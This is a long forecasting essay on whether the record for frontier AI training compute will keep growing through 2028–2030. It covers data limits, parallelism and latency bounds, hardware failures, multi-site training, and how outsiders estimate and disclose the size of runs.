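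Building good training tasks requires people who know the subject. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company, Trajectory Labs, builds them for several leading developers. He considers human expertise a severe bottleneck. To build tasks for defending models against malicious instructions, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few to hire.

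AI may be able to write and check more of the tasks itself, but this is the main point of disagreement. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects AI to find learning methods that need much less data, since people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models use. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that many skills depend on experience that nobody has recorded. Making millions of programming or mathematics problems seems achievable by 2028 because software can check the answers, but making as many realistic tasks in management or laboratory science would be much harder.

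Developers can afford to try. They spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer, and by some guesses they also use about 20 per cent of their compute to generate data.

### Will data be the limit before 2030?

If the record keeps growing 3.0-fold a year from Astra, it will reach the 300-trillion-token ceiling of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP in about October 2029. At 100 tokens per parameter, the ceiling falls to 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which the record would reach in spring 2028. The ceiling applies only to training on human text, so if reinforcement learning makes up half of each run's compute, both dates would be seven or eight months later.

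The estimated stock is larger than the 200 trillion tokens that the 2028 run would need. If the uncertainty about the stock follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that the true figure is below 200 trillion. Even then, the developer could train a larger model on less text, add synthetic data or spend more on reinforcement learning. If there is a one in three chance that these remedies are too weak to justify the full run, the chance that data limits the record in 2028 is about 10 per cent. By the end of 2029, staying on trend would take about 340 trillion tokens, and the same reasoning gives about a 20 per cent chance that data limits the record.

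Data is also a secondary risk in other forecasts. In 2023, Dario Amodei put the chance that scaling would stall for lack of data at 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projects a model in 2030 with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of the time. Starting from Grok 4, that would be about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, which at the usual ratio requires 1,300 trillion tokens, more than four times the estimated stock of text. Epoch AI expects synthetic data and other media to fill the gap. That is plausible for mathematics and code, but the run would depend on kinds of data whose value at that scale is still uncertain.

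## How many machines can train one model together?

Besides running many copies of a model, a developer must split each copy over many chips. In the 2028 example, one copy's 10 trillion parameters take up 20 terabytes at 16 bits each. The chips that share a copy must exchange results throughout the run, and the time this takes limits how many chips are worth adding.

### Four ways to split a small network

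An example network has four layers. In each layer, one table of parameters (a matrix) expands the 1,000 numbers that represent a token to 4,000, and a second matrix shrinks them back to 1,000. That makes 8 million parameters per layer and 32 million in all. The batch is 10,000 tokens.

With data parallelism, two chips each hold the whole network and process 5,000 tokens. They exchange gradients once per adjustment.

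With pipeline parallelism, one chip holds layers 1 and 2 and the other holds layers 3 and 4. For each token, the first chip sends 1,000 numbers to the second, and the second sends 1,000 back when the calculation runs backwards.

When two chips use tensor parallelism, each holds half of every matrix and can compute only part of each sum. The chips must add their partial sums together in every layer, on both the forward and backward passes, before either can continue.

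Expert parallelism needs a different model design, called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains several specialised sub-networks, or experts (here four, each of the original size), and a small router sends each token to one of them. Each chip holds some of the experts, and the 1,000 numbers representing a token are sent between chips whenever its next expert is on another chip.

The formulas in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, give the total traffic for this network.

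| Method | Numbers sent per adjustment, 2 chips | Numbers sent per adjustment, 4 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 64 million | 192 million |
| Pipeline | 20 million | 60 million |
| Tensor | 160 million | 480 million |
| Expert | 30 million | 45 million |

Tensor parallelism sends the most data and sends it most often, so developers usually keep it within a group of chips with very fast links, such as the eight GPUs in an H100 server. Large runs combine several methods because multiplying the number of ways each method splits the work gives the number of chips, while the traffic is closer to the sum. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, which trained on 4,096 GPUs with 64 copies of the model, 8 pipeline stages per copy and 8 GPUs per stage.

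### Why utilisation falls as chips are added

With four chips instead of two, each chip does half as much arithmetic. But for the first three methods, total traffic triples, so each chip handles 1.5 times as much traffic, and traffic per operation triples. At first the chips can avoid delays by calculating and communicating at the same time, but as more chips are added, they eventually finish their arithmetic and have to wait for the network.

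Pipelines also leave chips idle, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first tokens reach it. If the developer cuts the batch into pieces that follow each other through the pipeline, the idle share is:

(stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces)

With four stages, each is idle 75 per cent of the time if the batch goes through whole, and 20 per cent if it is split into 12 pieces. A newer schedule fills the gaps with calculations that no other stage depends on, and can remove the idle time if the batch is split into at least seven pieces.

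However, cutting the work into small pieces slows down each chip. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-adds in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Halving every dimension of a matrix multiplication cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. When the matrices are smaller than about 900 by 900, the chip spends more time moving numbers than multiplying them.

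Meta saw a mild version of this with Llama 3 405B in 2024. It reported that utilisation fell from 43 per cent on 8,192 GPUs to 41 per cent on 16,384, because it kept the batch the same size and each copy of the model had less data to process. Other teams have had worse results. According to *When Scaling Fails* (2026), training jobs often speed up well on a small number of machines and then level off, in many cases because of the network. That paper covers shared clusters, though, and a frontier developer can design a network around one run.

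### How large can an efficient run be?

Testing the limits directly would take millions of GPUs, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a mathematical model and a simulation. The network they model is a simplified stack of layers like those in the example. It omits the step in which a language model compares tokens with each other, along with several smaller operations, because matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic.

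The simulated training runs last three months and use 20 training tokens per parameter. For each amount of training compute, the model's size, depth and batch size are estimated from past trends. A search through all the ways of splitting the model then finds the smallest cluster that can finish within three months. The results are optimistic because the simulated GPUs never fail.

On H100s, utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain once a training run reaches about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A 90-day run of that size would need 2.6 million H100s at full speed, and more in practice. The limit is lower for the H100 than for the older A100 because arithmetic speed improved more than the memory and network links did.

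A developer with enough money could still do a larger run, but it would use its hardware less efficiently. Past the threshold, utilisation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so doubling the cluster makes training only 1.6 to 1.7 times faster.

### The delay limit

Money can't buy a way past the second limit. Each layer needs the previous layer's result, and each adjustment needs the previous adjustment's, so a run contains a long chain of steps that no number of chips can shorten. Every layer has two matrix multiplications, and the calculation passes through it forwards and backwards, which makes four delays per layer:

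adjustments × layers × 4 × minimum delay ≤ length of the run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the minimum delay at 9 microseconds. They measured that even the smallest matrix multiplication on an A100 takes 4.5 microseconds, and sending the result to other chips takes about as long. With 100 layers, one adjustment takes at least 100 × 4 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. A 90-day run lasts 7.8 million seconds, so it can make at most 2.16 billion adjustments.

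With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model could read 8.6 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have 4.3 × 10^14 parameters, and the run would use:

6 × 4.3 × 10^14 × 8.6 × 10^15 ≈ 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP

GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 24,000 times below this limit and 21 times below the efficiency threshold. Cost would stop developers long before the delay would. At September 2024 rental prices, even 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars.

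The delay would hardly affect the 2028 example either. Judging by past models, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have about 285 layers. Over the run's 2.5 million adjustments, these delays would then take up at least seven hours of the 100 days.

### The assumptions that matter most

Both limits grow with the square of the batch size and shrink with the square of the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect batch size and the number of layers to grow at about the same pace, which would keep the ratio near 4 million tokens to 100 layers. The evidence on batch size has improved since their paper, but they found little research on how many layers a large model needs.

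With a batch of 80 million tokens, the middle value for the 2028 run, and 285 layers, the ratio is seven times higher, which raises both limits 49-fold. When Epoch AI put Zhang and colleagues' growth rate for batch sizes into the full simulation, the efficiency threshold similarly rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP. With the still faster growth that DeepSeek reported, it reached 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

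Hardware has changed since 2024 as well. When network and memory speed are the bottleneck, their formulas imply:

efficiency threshold ∝ (GPUs per fast group × memory speed × outside link speed² ÷ arithmetic speed²)²

Nvidia's GB200 racks connect 72 GPUs in each fast group, up from eight GPUs. Each GPU does arithmetic 2.5 times faster than an H100 but has the same 400 gigabit-per-second link outside its group. If memory is also 2.5 times faster, the threshold rises by a factor of (9 × 2.5 ÷ 2.5²)², or about 13, whereas it would have fallen if the groups had stayed the same size.

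The table applies each change separately to the original estimates.

| Change | Efficiency threshold (FLOP) | Delay limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None (H100s, 90 days) | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^31 |
| Batch of 17 million tokens, 285 layers | 4 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^31 |
| Run of 150 days | 6 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^31 |
| GB200 racks | 2.6 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^31 |
| Batch of 80 million tokens, 285 layers | 1 × 10^30 | 1 × 10^33 |

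The second row uses the level at which Merrill and colleagues found the critical batch size stopped growing, so even this pessimistic case raises the threshold.

Mixtures of experts could lower both limits. With the same batch, splitting each layer into eight experts would cut them to an eighth, because each expert sees only an eighth of the tokens. The simulation assumes that the useful batch grows with the square root of the number of experts, which would cancel the loss, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had no firm evidence for that assumption.

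### When chips fail

A real cluster also loses time to broken hardware. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, as *MoFa* (2025) recounts. That is one failure per GPU every 5.8 years. At the same rate, Astra's 100,000 GPUs would have had a failure every half hour, and a million GPUs would have one every three minutes.

In an ordinary run, one failure stops every chip until the developer isolates the fault and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. If each interruption wasted ten minutes, Meta would have lost about 5 per cent of its time, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose a third. Larger clusters therefore need a way to keep training without the broken part.

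In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google simulated three ways of handling failures. The table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training.

| Chips | Whole run stops | Run shrinks to the working chips | Eight independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
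| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

In the middle column, the run still pauses briefly while the software removes the failed chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88 per cent for independent groups with 27 per cent for conventional training, but the fairer comparison is with 58 per cent.

The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, nearly six times as often as Meta's did. At Meta's rate, the results for 150,000 chips would apply to about 870,000. A run of that size could spend 88 per cent of its time training without being split into independent groups, so failures are more likely to raise the cost of a run in 2028 than to limit its size.

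Published utilisation figures for the largest clusters are scarce. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a median GPU utilisation of about 52 per cent in Microsoft's production clusters, but that figure covers many separate jobs, so it is a poor guide to one large run. The hardware calculation for Astra assumes about 40 per cent, which is in line with Meta's experience on 16,384 GPUs, but it is unknown whether developers achieve the same with a million.

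### Can a run use several sites?

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place could link several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers an extreme case: a 10-gigawatt training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States and connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would use ordinary data parallelism, combining their gradients before each update to the model.

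The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters, and each batch has 1.1 billion tokens. To finish in 100 days, the sites must process a batch every 4.8 seconds. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so the distance between sites adds 24 milliseconds per batch. Sending 72 trillion 16-bit numbers over links of 6 petabits per second adds another 0.19 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during these delays, the run would take less than 5 per cent longer.

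Links that fast would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, because extra fibre adds little to the cost of digging the trench.

The 2028 example is less demanding. Its model has 10 trillion parameters, and each adjustment is allowed 3.5 seconds. Two sites 1,000 kilometres apart would need a link of about 1 petabit per second to keep the slowdown to 5 per cent.

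Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer a single site when one can supply enough power. Long links add points of failure, and fibre routes across several states need many permits. A single campus can also run future training methods that need much more communication.

### Synchronising less often

Developers can use far slower links if the sites synchronise less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site makes many adjustments to its own copy of the model. The sites then average their changes and use the result to update a shared model, from which they all continue. With 500 adjustments between exchanges, they send 500 times less data. In the 2028 example, exchanging every 100 adjustments would reduce the required link speed from 1 petabit to about 10 terabits per second.

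The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns less from the same compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each doubling of the number of sites reduces effective compute by the same proportion, the factor is about 1.14 for two sites and 6 for 10,000. This loss makes a large run less worthwhile, but it does not directly lower the record because the number of operations stays the same.

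Later versions reduce the communication further. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends a different part of the model at each step, shortens the numbers it sends to 4 bits and keeps training while the data travels. With these changes, training needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism.

Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) lets the sites train at different speeds. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of machines are ready, and gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more data. A group that breaks down can rejoin later. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method lowered the bandwidth needed from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

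The results suggest, but don't settle, that models trained this way are about as good as conventionally trained ones. With eight groups and no failures, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for conventional training. That gap is within the noise, but benchmark averages are too coarse to rule out a modest loss of compute. Training the model also used only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 30,000 times less than Astra. Douillard and colleagues find that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, though their largest benchmark comparison was at 9 billion parameters.

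Other researchers are relaxing the requirements further. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact exchange between all sites with an approximate one that keeps the differences between them small, and reports results comparable to or nearly the same as DiLoCo's. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that 5 bits per number were enough, and that sites could miss 2 per cent of exchanges with little harm to training. The simulated network had only 22,000 parameters, so this is weak evidence about frontier models.

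Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. A remote site can generate attempts with a slightly outdated model and needs only an occasional new copy. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, a link of 1 terabit per second could deliver a copy in 16 seconds. In the earlier example, where the developer keeps one attempt in four, generating attempts takes more than half of the operations in this stage, and all of that work could be done at remote sites.

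### The largest runs over more than one site

Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear. The largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, held the compute record at the time. Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. In 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

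Training over the public internet is much further behind. The largest such pretraining runs by late 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so Astra's total is at least 1,500 times higher. The compute used in these runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI doubts that such projects can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

Leading companies have been preparing for larger runs over private links. In 2024 SemiAnalysis reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to train across several campuses. Its founder, Dylan Patel, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. None of the three record holders since Gemini 1.0 Ultra is known to have needed several distant sites, and OpenAI trained Astra at a single site.

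Training across more than one site could therefore exceed the single-site ceiling of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP for 2028. Two sites with 2 million H100-equivalents each would have slightly more computing power than Hyperion, and a fast link between them would cost little compared with the chips. Persuading a developer to commit both sites to one model would be harder than linking them.

### When would parallelisability be the tightest limit?

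Parallelisability is unlikely to be the tightest limit in 2028. The original efficiency threshold of 2 × 10^28 FLOP is already above the central estimates for supply at one site and for demand, and newer hardware alone raises it to about 2.6 × 10^29. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust their formula only to within one or two orders of magnitude. If the higher figure has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the true threshold is below 1.3 × 10^28. Even then, a developer could still complete the run, with some loss of utilisation.

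If the record grows 3.0-fold a year from Astra, it will reach the original threshold in mid-2029 and the higher one in late 2031. At 4.3-fold growth, it would reach them in late 2028 and mid-2030. The limit could come sooner if developers add chips once training runs stop getting longer, as Epoch AI suggests they might, or if very sparse mixtures of experts do not train well with larger batches. Larger batches or faster links between racks would delay it.

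## Will the largest run be published, and will its size be known?

A training run sets a record in this forecast only when its developer announces the model. Even then, outsiders usually have to estimate the run's size. OpenAI has not published a total for GPT-6 Astra, so the current record of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is an estimate by Epoch AI.

### Four ways to estimate a run

If the developer describes the model and its data, outsiders can count the operations. Epoch AI does this layer by layer for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*. The forward pass takes 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token, and including the backward pass triples this. Over 300,000 training steps of 25,000 tokens each, the total is 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut 6 × parameters × tokens gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more, because it includes 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which involve no multiplication. Without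 them it gives 6.8 × 10^18.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by training time, peak speed per chip and utilisation, as in the calculation for Astra. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. At a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, that is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent, so the true figure could be up to two thirds higher.

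A forecaster who knows what a run cost can also estimate its compute by guessing the hourly price of the chips. Willison (2025) reproduces a correction in which Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and used less than 10^26 FLOP. At an illustrative $3 an hour for an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, $30 million buys 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A cost of $20 million at $4 an hour would give half that estimate, and $50 million at $2 an hour would give two and a half times the original estimate.

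The last resort is to estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curves to estimate another model's compute from its scores, and checks the estimate against the chips the developer is likely to have. This works badly when algorithms are improving quickly. If they become three times as efficient each year and the comparison models are a year older, the estimate will be three times too high. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute, so an estimate based on benchmark scores alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 as the larger training run.

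### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three confidence grades, which stand for 90 per cent ranges. The last column applies each range to Astra's estimate.

| Grade | Range either way | Typical evidence | Range around 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | Developer's own technical details | 3.1 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^27 |
| Likely | 10 times | Detailed leak, or size of a known data centre | 9.4 × 10^25 to 9.4 × 10^27 |
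| Speculative | 31 times | Guesses about chips and time, or models of similar ability | 3.0 × 10^25 to 2.9 × 10^28 |

In an example from Our World in Data, an estimate would be graded Confident if a developer's technical paper said that training used 30,000 H100s for 45 days. Having to guess the utilisation doesn't by itself lower the grade. The estimate for GPT-4, which set the record in 2023, is only Speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

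Astra should be graded Likely at best by these criteria, because OpenAI has disclosed the approximate number of GPUs but not the training time, utilisation or numerical precision. The grade also reflects the least certain of three figures (compute, parameters and dataset size), so it can understate how much outsiders know about compute. Plausible inputs to the hardware calculation for Astra give 4.3 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits. Even with some 8-bit arithmetic, a factor of three either way is a reasonable 90 per cent range.

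### How much is missing

About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and the gaps are mostly among closed models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 systems he selected from the public record up to 12 August 2026. All 35 models with public parameters had a compute figure, but 19 of the 27 closed models had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa warns that the sample is not a complete list of releases, and its cutoff came before Astra.

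Costa also argues that forecasters can't treat the missing figures as random, because whether a figure is missing depends on the developer's policy on access and disclosure. This matters more for a maximum than for an average. If one model without a figure used 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the recorded maximum of 9.4 × 10^26 would be 37 per cent too low, however accurate the other entries were.

*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) includes a timeline of leading models. No developer has published the training compute for any model in it, and almost none of the models from the past year has even an estimate. A companion article, *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026), calls on companies to publish the compute used to train their models, since they already have the numbers.

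Our World in Data notes that the seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic may be absent because its models are smaller or because nobody has been able to estimate the compute used to train its largest ones.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, partly answered that question on 4 December 2026, when he wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. He attributed this to better algorithms, which he said had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities.

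Kaplan expects this to continue. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any single run, even with no limits on the pace of its internal research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

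Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure that day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the disclosure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but considered the matter too important to keep secret. He also said Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than its rivals, although it could not see their data. If he is right, the low figures for Claude give little reason to lower the estimate for Astra.

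Neither man said which models were above 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, pointed out that "most" allows for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's largest models, being above it, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He thought the models below it were probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0.

Nesov had estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. He now guesses 16-bit arithmetic and about 25,000 H100s. Each change halves the total, bringing it to about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. He also lowered his guess for the number of active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion.

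Before Anthropic's disclosure, *My picture of the present in AI* gave an outside estimate of about 10^27 FLOP for Mythos. It assumed 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 8 bits and 40 per cent utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If that was too high by the same factor of four as Nesov's Opus estimate, the true figure is about 3 × 10^26, the number Nesov uses as an example for Fable 5.0. If 3 × 10^26 is the central estimate for Mythos, and the 90 per cent ranges are a factor of four either way for Mythos and three for Astra, the chance that Mythos used more compute than Astra is about one in seven.

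Other readers were more interested in secrecy. The commenter backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, and another, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier than expected. Both points concern dangerous capabilities, but a secret run large enough to beat Astra would still need a very large cluster.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

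Suppose three developers each train a model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and outsiders independently estimate each run at either half (3 × 10^26) or double (1.2 × 10^27) the true figure, with equal probability. The highest estimate is double the true figure unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. The recorded maximum is therefore double the true maximum seven times out of eight, even though each estimate is equally likely to be too low or too high.

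The table shows how far the highest estimate typically exceeds the truth when several runs are the same size and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Number of equal runs | Confident (3 times) | Likely (10 times) | Speculative (31 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times too high | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 11 |

The bias is smaller if one run really is larger than the rest. The estimate for Astra is 1.9 times the estimate for Grok 4. If their true sizes differ by that much, and both estimates have a 90 per cent range of a factor of three, the higher estimate will typically be only about 15 per cent too high. OpenAI also called Astra its largest run, which is separate evidence that it is large.

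The forecaster should lower the starting figure slightly to correct for this bias if the question is about the true maximum, but should leave the bias in if the question will be settled by the highest figure in Epoch AI's database.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers already have models stronger than any they sell. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. The August model had a pretraining loss of 0.238, close to the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The November model had a loss of 0.225 and scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. OpenAI has also reported results for an unreleased model from November that predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

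A lower loss can come from better methods, so these results don't show that any of the models broke the compute record. Nesov suspects that Anthropic's strongest internal model benefits from new training methods rather than a larger run. He expects the run that Anthropic postponed to January 2027 to be larger, at perhaps 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. That would be 60 per cent more than Astra, but it would count only if Anthropic announces the model and outsiders can estimate its size.

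Companies have a strong reason to release a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they can also keep it for their own research or use it to train smaller models for sale. An unnamed point on a chart probably wouldn't count as an announcement under the 2019 rules, though it might fit the newer Metaculus wording.

The wait between training and announcement varies. OpenAI finished training the base version of GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced the model seven months later, in March 2023. Astra's wait was probably a few days or weeks, counting reinforcement learning as part of the run. The commentator's page *GPT 6* puts the end of Astra's pretraining at about July 2026, followed by reinforcement learning that paused on 14 August and resumed on 28 August. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at first only to a limited number of organisations, as PC Gamer reported.

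### What developers must disclose

Current laws give regulators more information about compute than they give the public. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also record the training compute and training time in technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request but the developer need not publish. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but its largest size category for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which is little help in estimating a frontier model's training compute.

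California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, but the report need not include the model's training compute. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. A 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

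The public can therefore learn at most that a model is above a threshold, and may not be able to tell even that, because a developer may publish the same kind of report for a smaller model. McCandlish says Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That would bring more models under the rules without revealing the size of the largest run.

Outside evaluators may not reveal the size of the largest run if its developer doesn't. METR, a nonprofit, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Training compute could count as such information.

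### Adding delay and error to a forecast

A forecast should add a publication delay if it starts from the date a site opens, but not if it extends the trend in past announcement dates, which already include the delay.

Suppose a developer is certain to train a model with 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP at a site due to open on 1 January 2028, and that the record will otherwise be 5 × 10^27. The site opens three months late on average, with a standard deviation of three months, and the run takes five months. The wait before the announcement averages two months, with a standard deviation of one and a half months. The forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that the developer announces the model, and an 80 per cent chance that outsiders can then credibly estimate its training compute. The last column shows the average of the two possible records on a logarithmic scale.

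| Condition for the end of 2028 | Chance | Average record (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Training has finished | 91% | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| The announcement would also be in time | 72% | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| The developer chooses to announce it | 65% | 9.3 × 10^27 |
| Outsiders can estimate its size | 52% | 8.2 × 10^27 |

The 80 per cent is higher than one would expect from Costa's figures for closed models, because a record run needs a site that analysts can see in satellite images, and companies like to publicise their largest clusters. For a question about the true maximum, only the first three rows apply.

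Measurement error widens the range around the forecast. If the forecast of the true record has a 90 per cent range of a factor of F either way, and the eventual estimate has a range of a factor of M, independent errors combine as:

log(combined factor) = √((log F)² + (log M)²)

With F = 3 and M = 3, the combined factor is 4.7. For a central forecast of 10^28 FLOP, the range widens from between 3.3 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^28 to between 2.1 × 10^27 and 4.7 × 10^28. With a Likely estimate, M is 10 and the combined factor is about 13, so most of the uncertainty about the published figure would come from the measurement. If the question is about the true maximum, the error in the final estimate doesn't matter, but the error in the estimate for Astra does, because it carries over into any forecast that starts from Astra.

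## How well have earlier forecasts done, and does breaking up the question help?

Participants in the 2019 workshop wrote down first guesses before splitting their question into parts. They guessed whether, by 2024, there would have been a two-year period in which the record failed to double, and likewise for growing eightfold and 32-fold. Six people answered all three questions, and a seventh answered only the eightfold one. One person gave ranges, and the table uses their midpoints.

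| Growth missed in some two-year period | Lowest probability | Median | Highest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 23% | 48% | Depends on the compute estimates |
| 8-fold | 40% | 50% | 73% | Happened |
| 32-fold | 60% | 81% | 90% | Happened |

### What the record did

AlphaGo Zero probably held the record at the start of 2019, and GPT-3 held it two years later. The workshop's notes put AlphaGo Zero at 1.8 petaFLOP/s-days, but the figure should be 1,800, because the notes again leave out the word "thousand". *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) puts GPT-3 at 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, so the record grew 2.02-fold in those two years. Growth could have reached eightfold only if AlphaGo Zero had used less than 460 petaFLOP/s-days, a quarter of the estimate. The later jump to GPT-4 doesn't change the answers to the eightfold and 32-fold questions, because one slow period was enough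 to settle them.

Whether the record always doubled is much less clear, because 2.02 is so close to 2.

| Record holder in early 2019 | PetaFLOP/s-days | Growth by early 2021 | Did the record double? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, workshop's figure | 1,800 | 2.02 | Only just |
| AlphaGo Zero, using Alex Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 | 2,400 | 1.5 | No |
| AlphaStar, highest figure in the workshop's notes | 28,000 | 1.0 | No |

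The AlphaStar figure is probably far too high. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, in a passage Hadshar quotes, put AlphaStar at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP (1,500 petaFLOP/s-days), which would mean it never held the record. If the higher figure were right, PaLM would have beaten the record by only 3 per cent in April 2022, and the record would not have doubled until GPT-4 in March 2023.

The high AlphaStar figures also misled the participants, who compared AlphaStar with AlphaGo Zero and concluded that compute was still growing tenfold a year. By Cotra's estimate, it had stopped growing.

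The commenter who allowed for jumps in the record predicted 200,000 petaFLOP/s-days for July 2020, 55 times GPT-3's total. Most of the error came from starting at 28,000 when the record was about 1,800, which accounts for a factor of 16. The remaining factor of 3.5 came from expecting sevenfold growth when the record only doubled.

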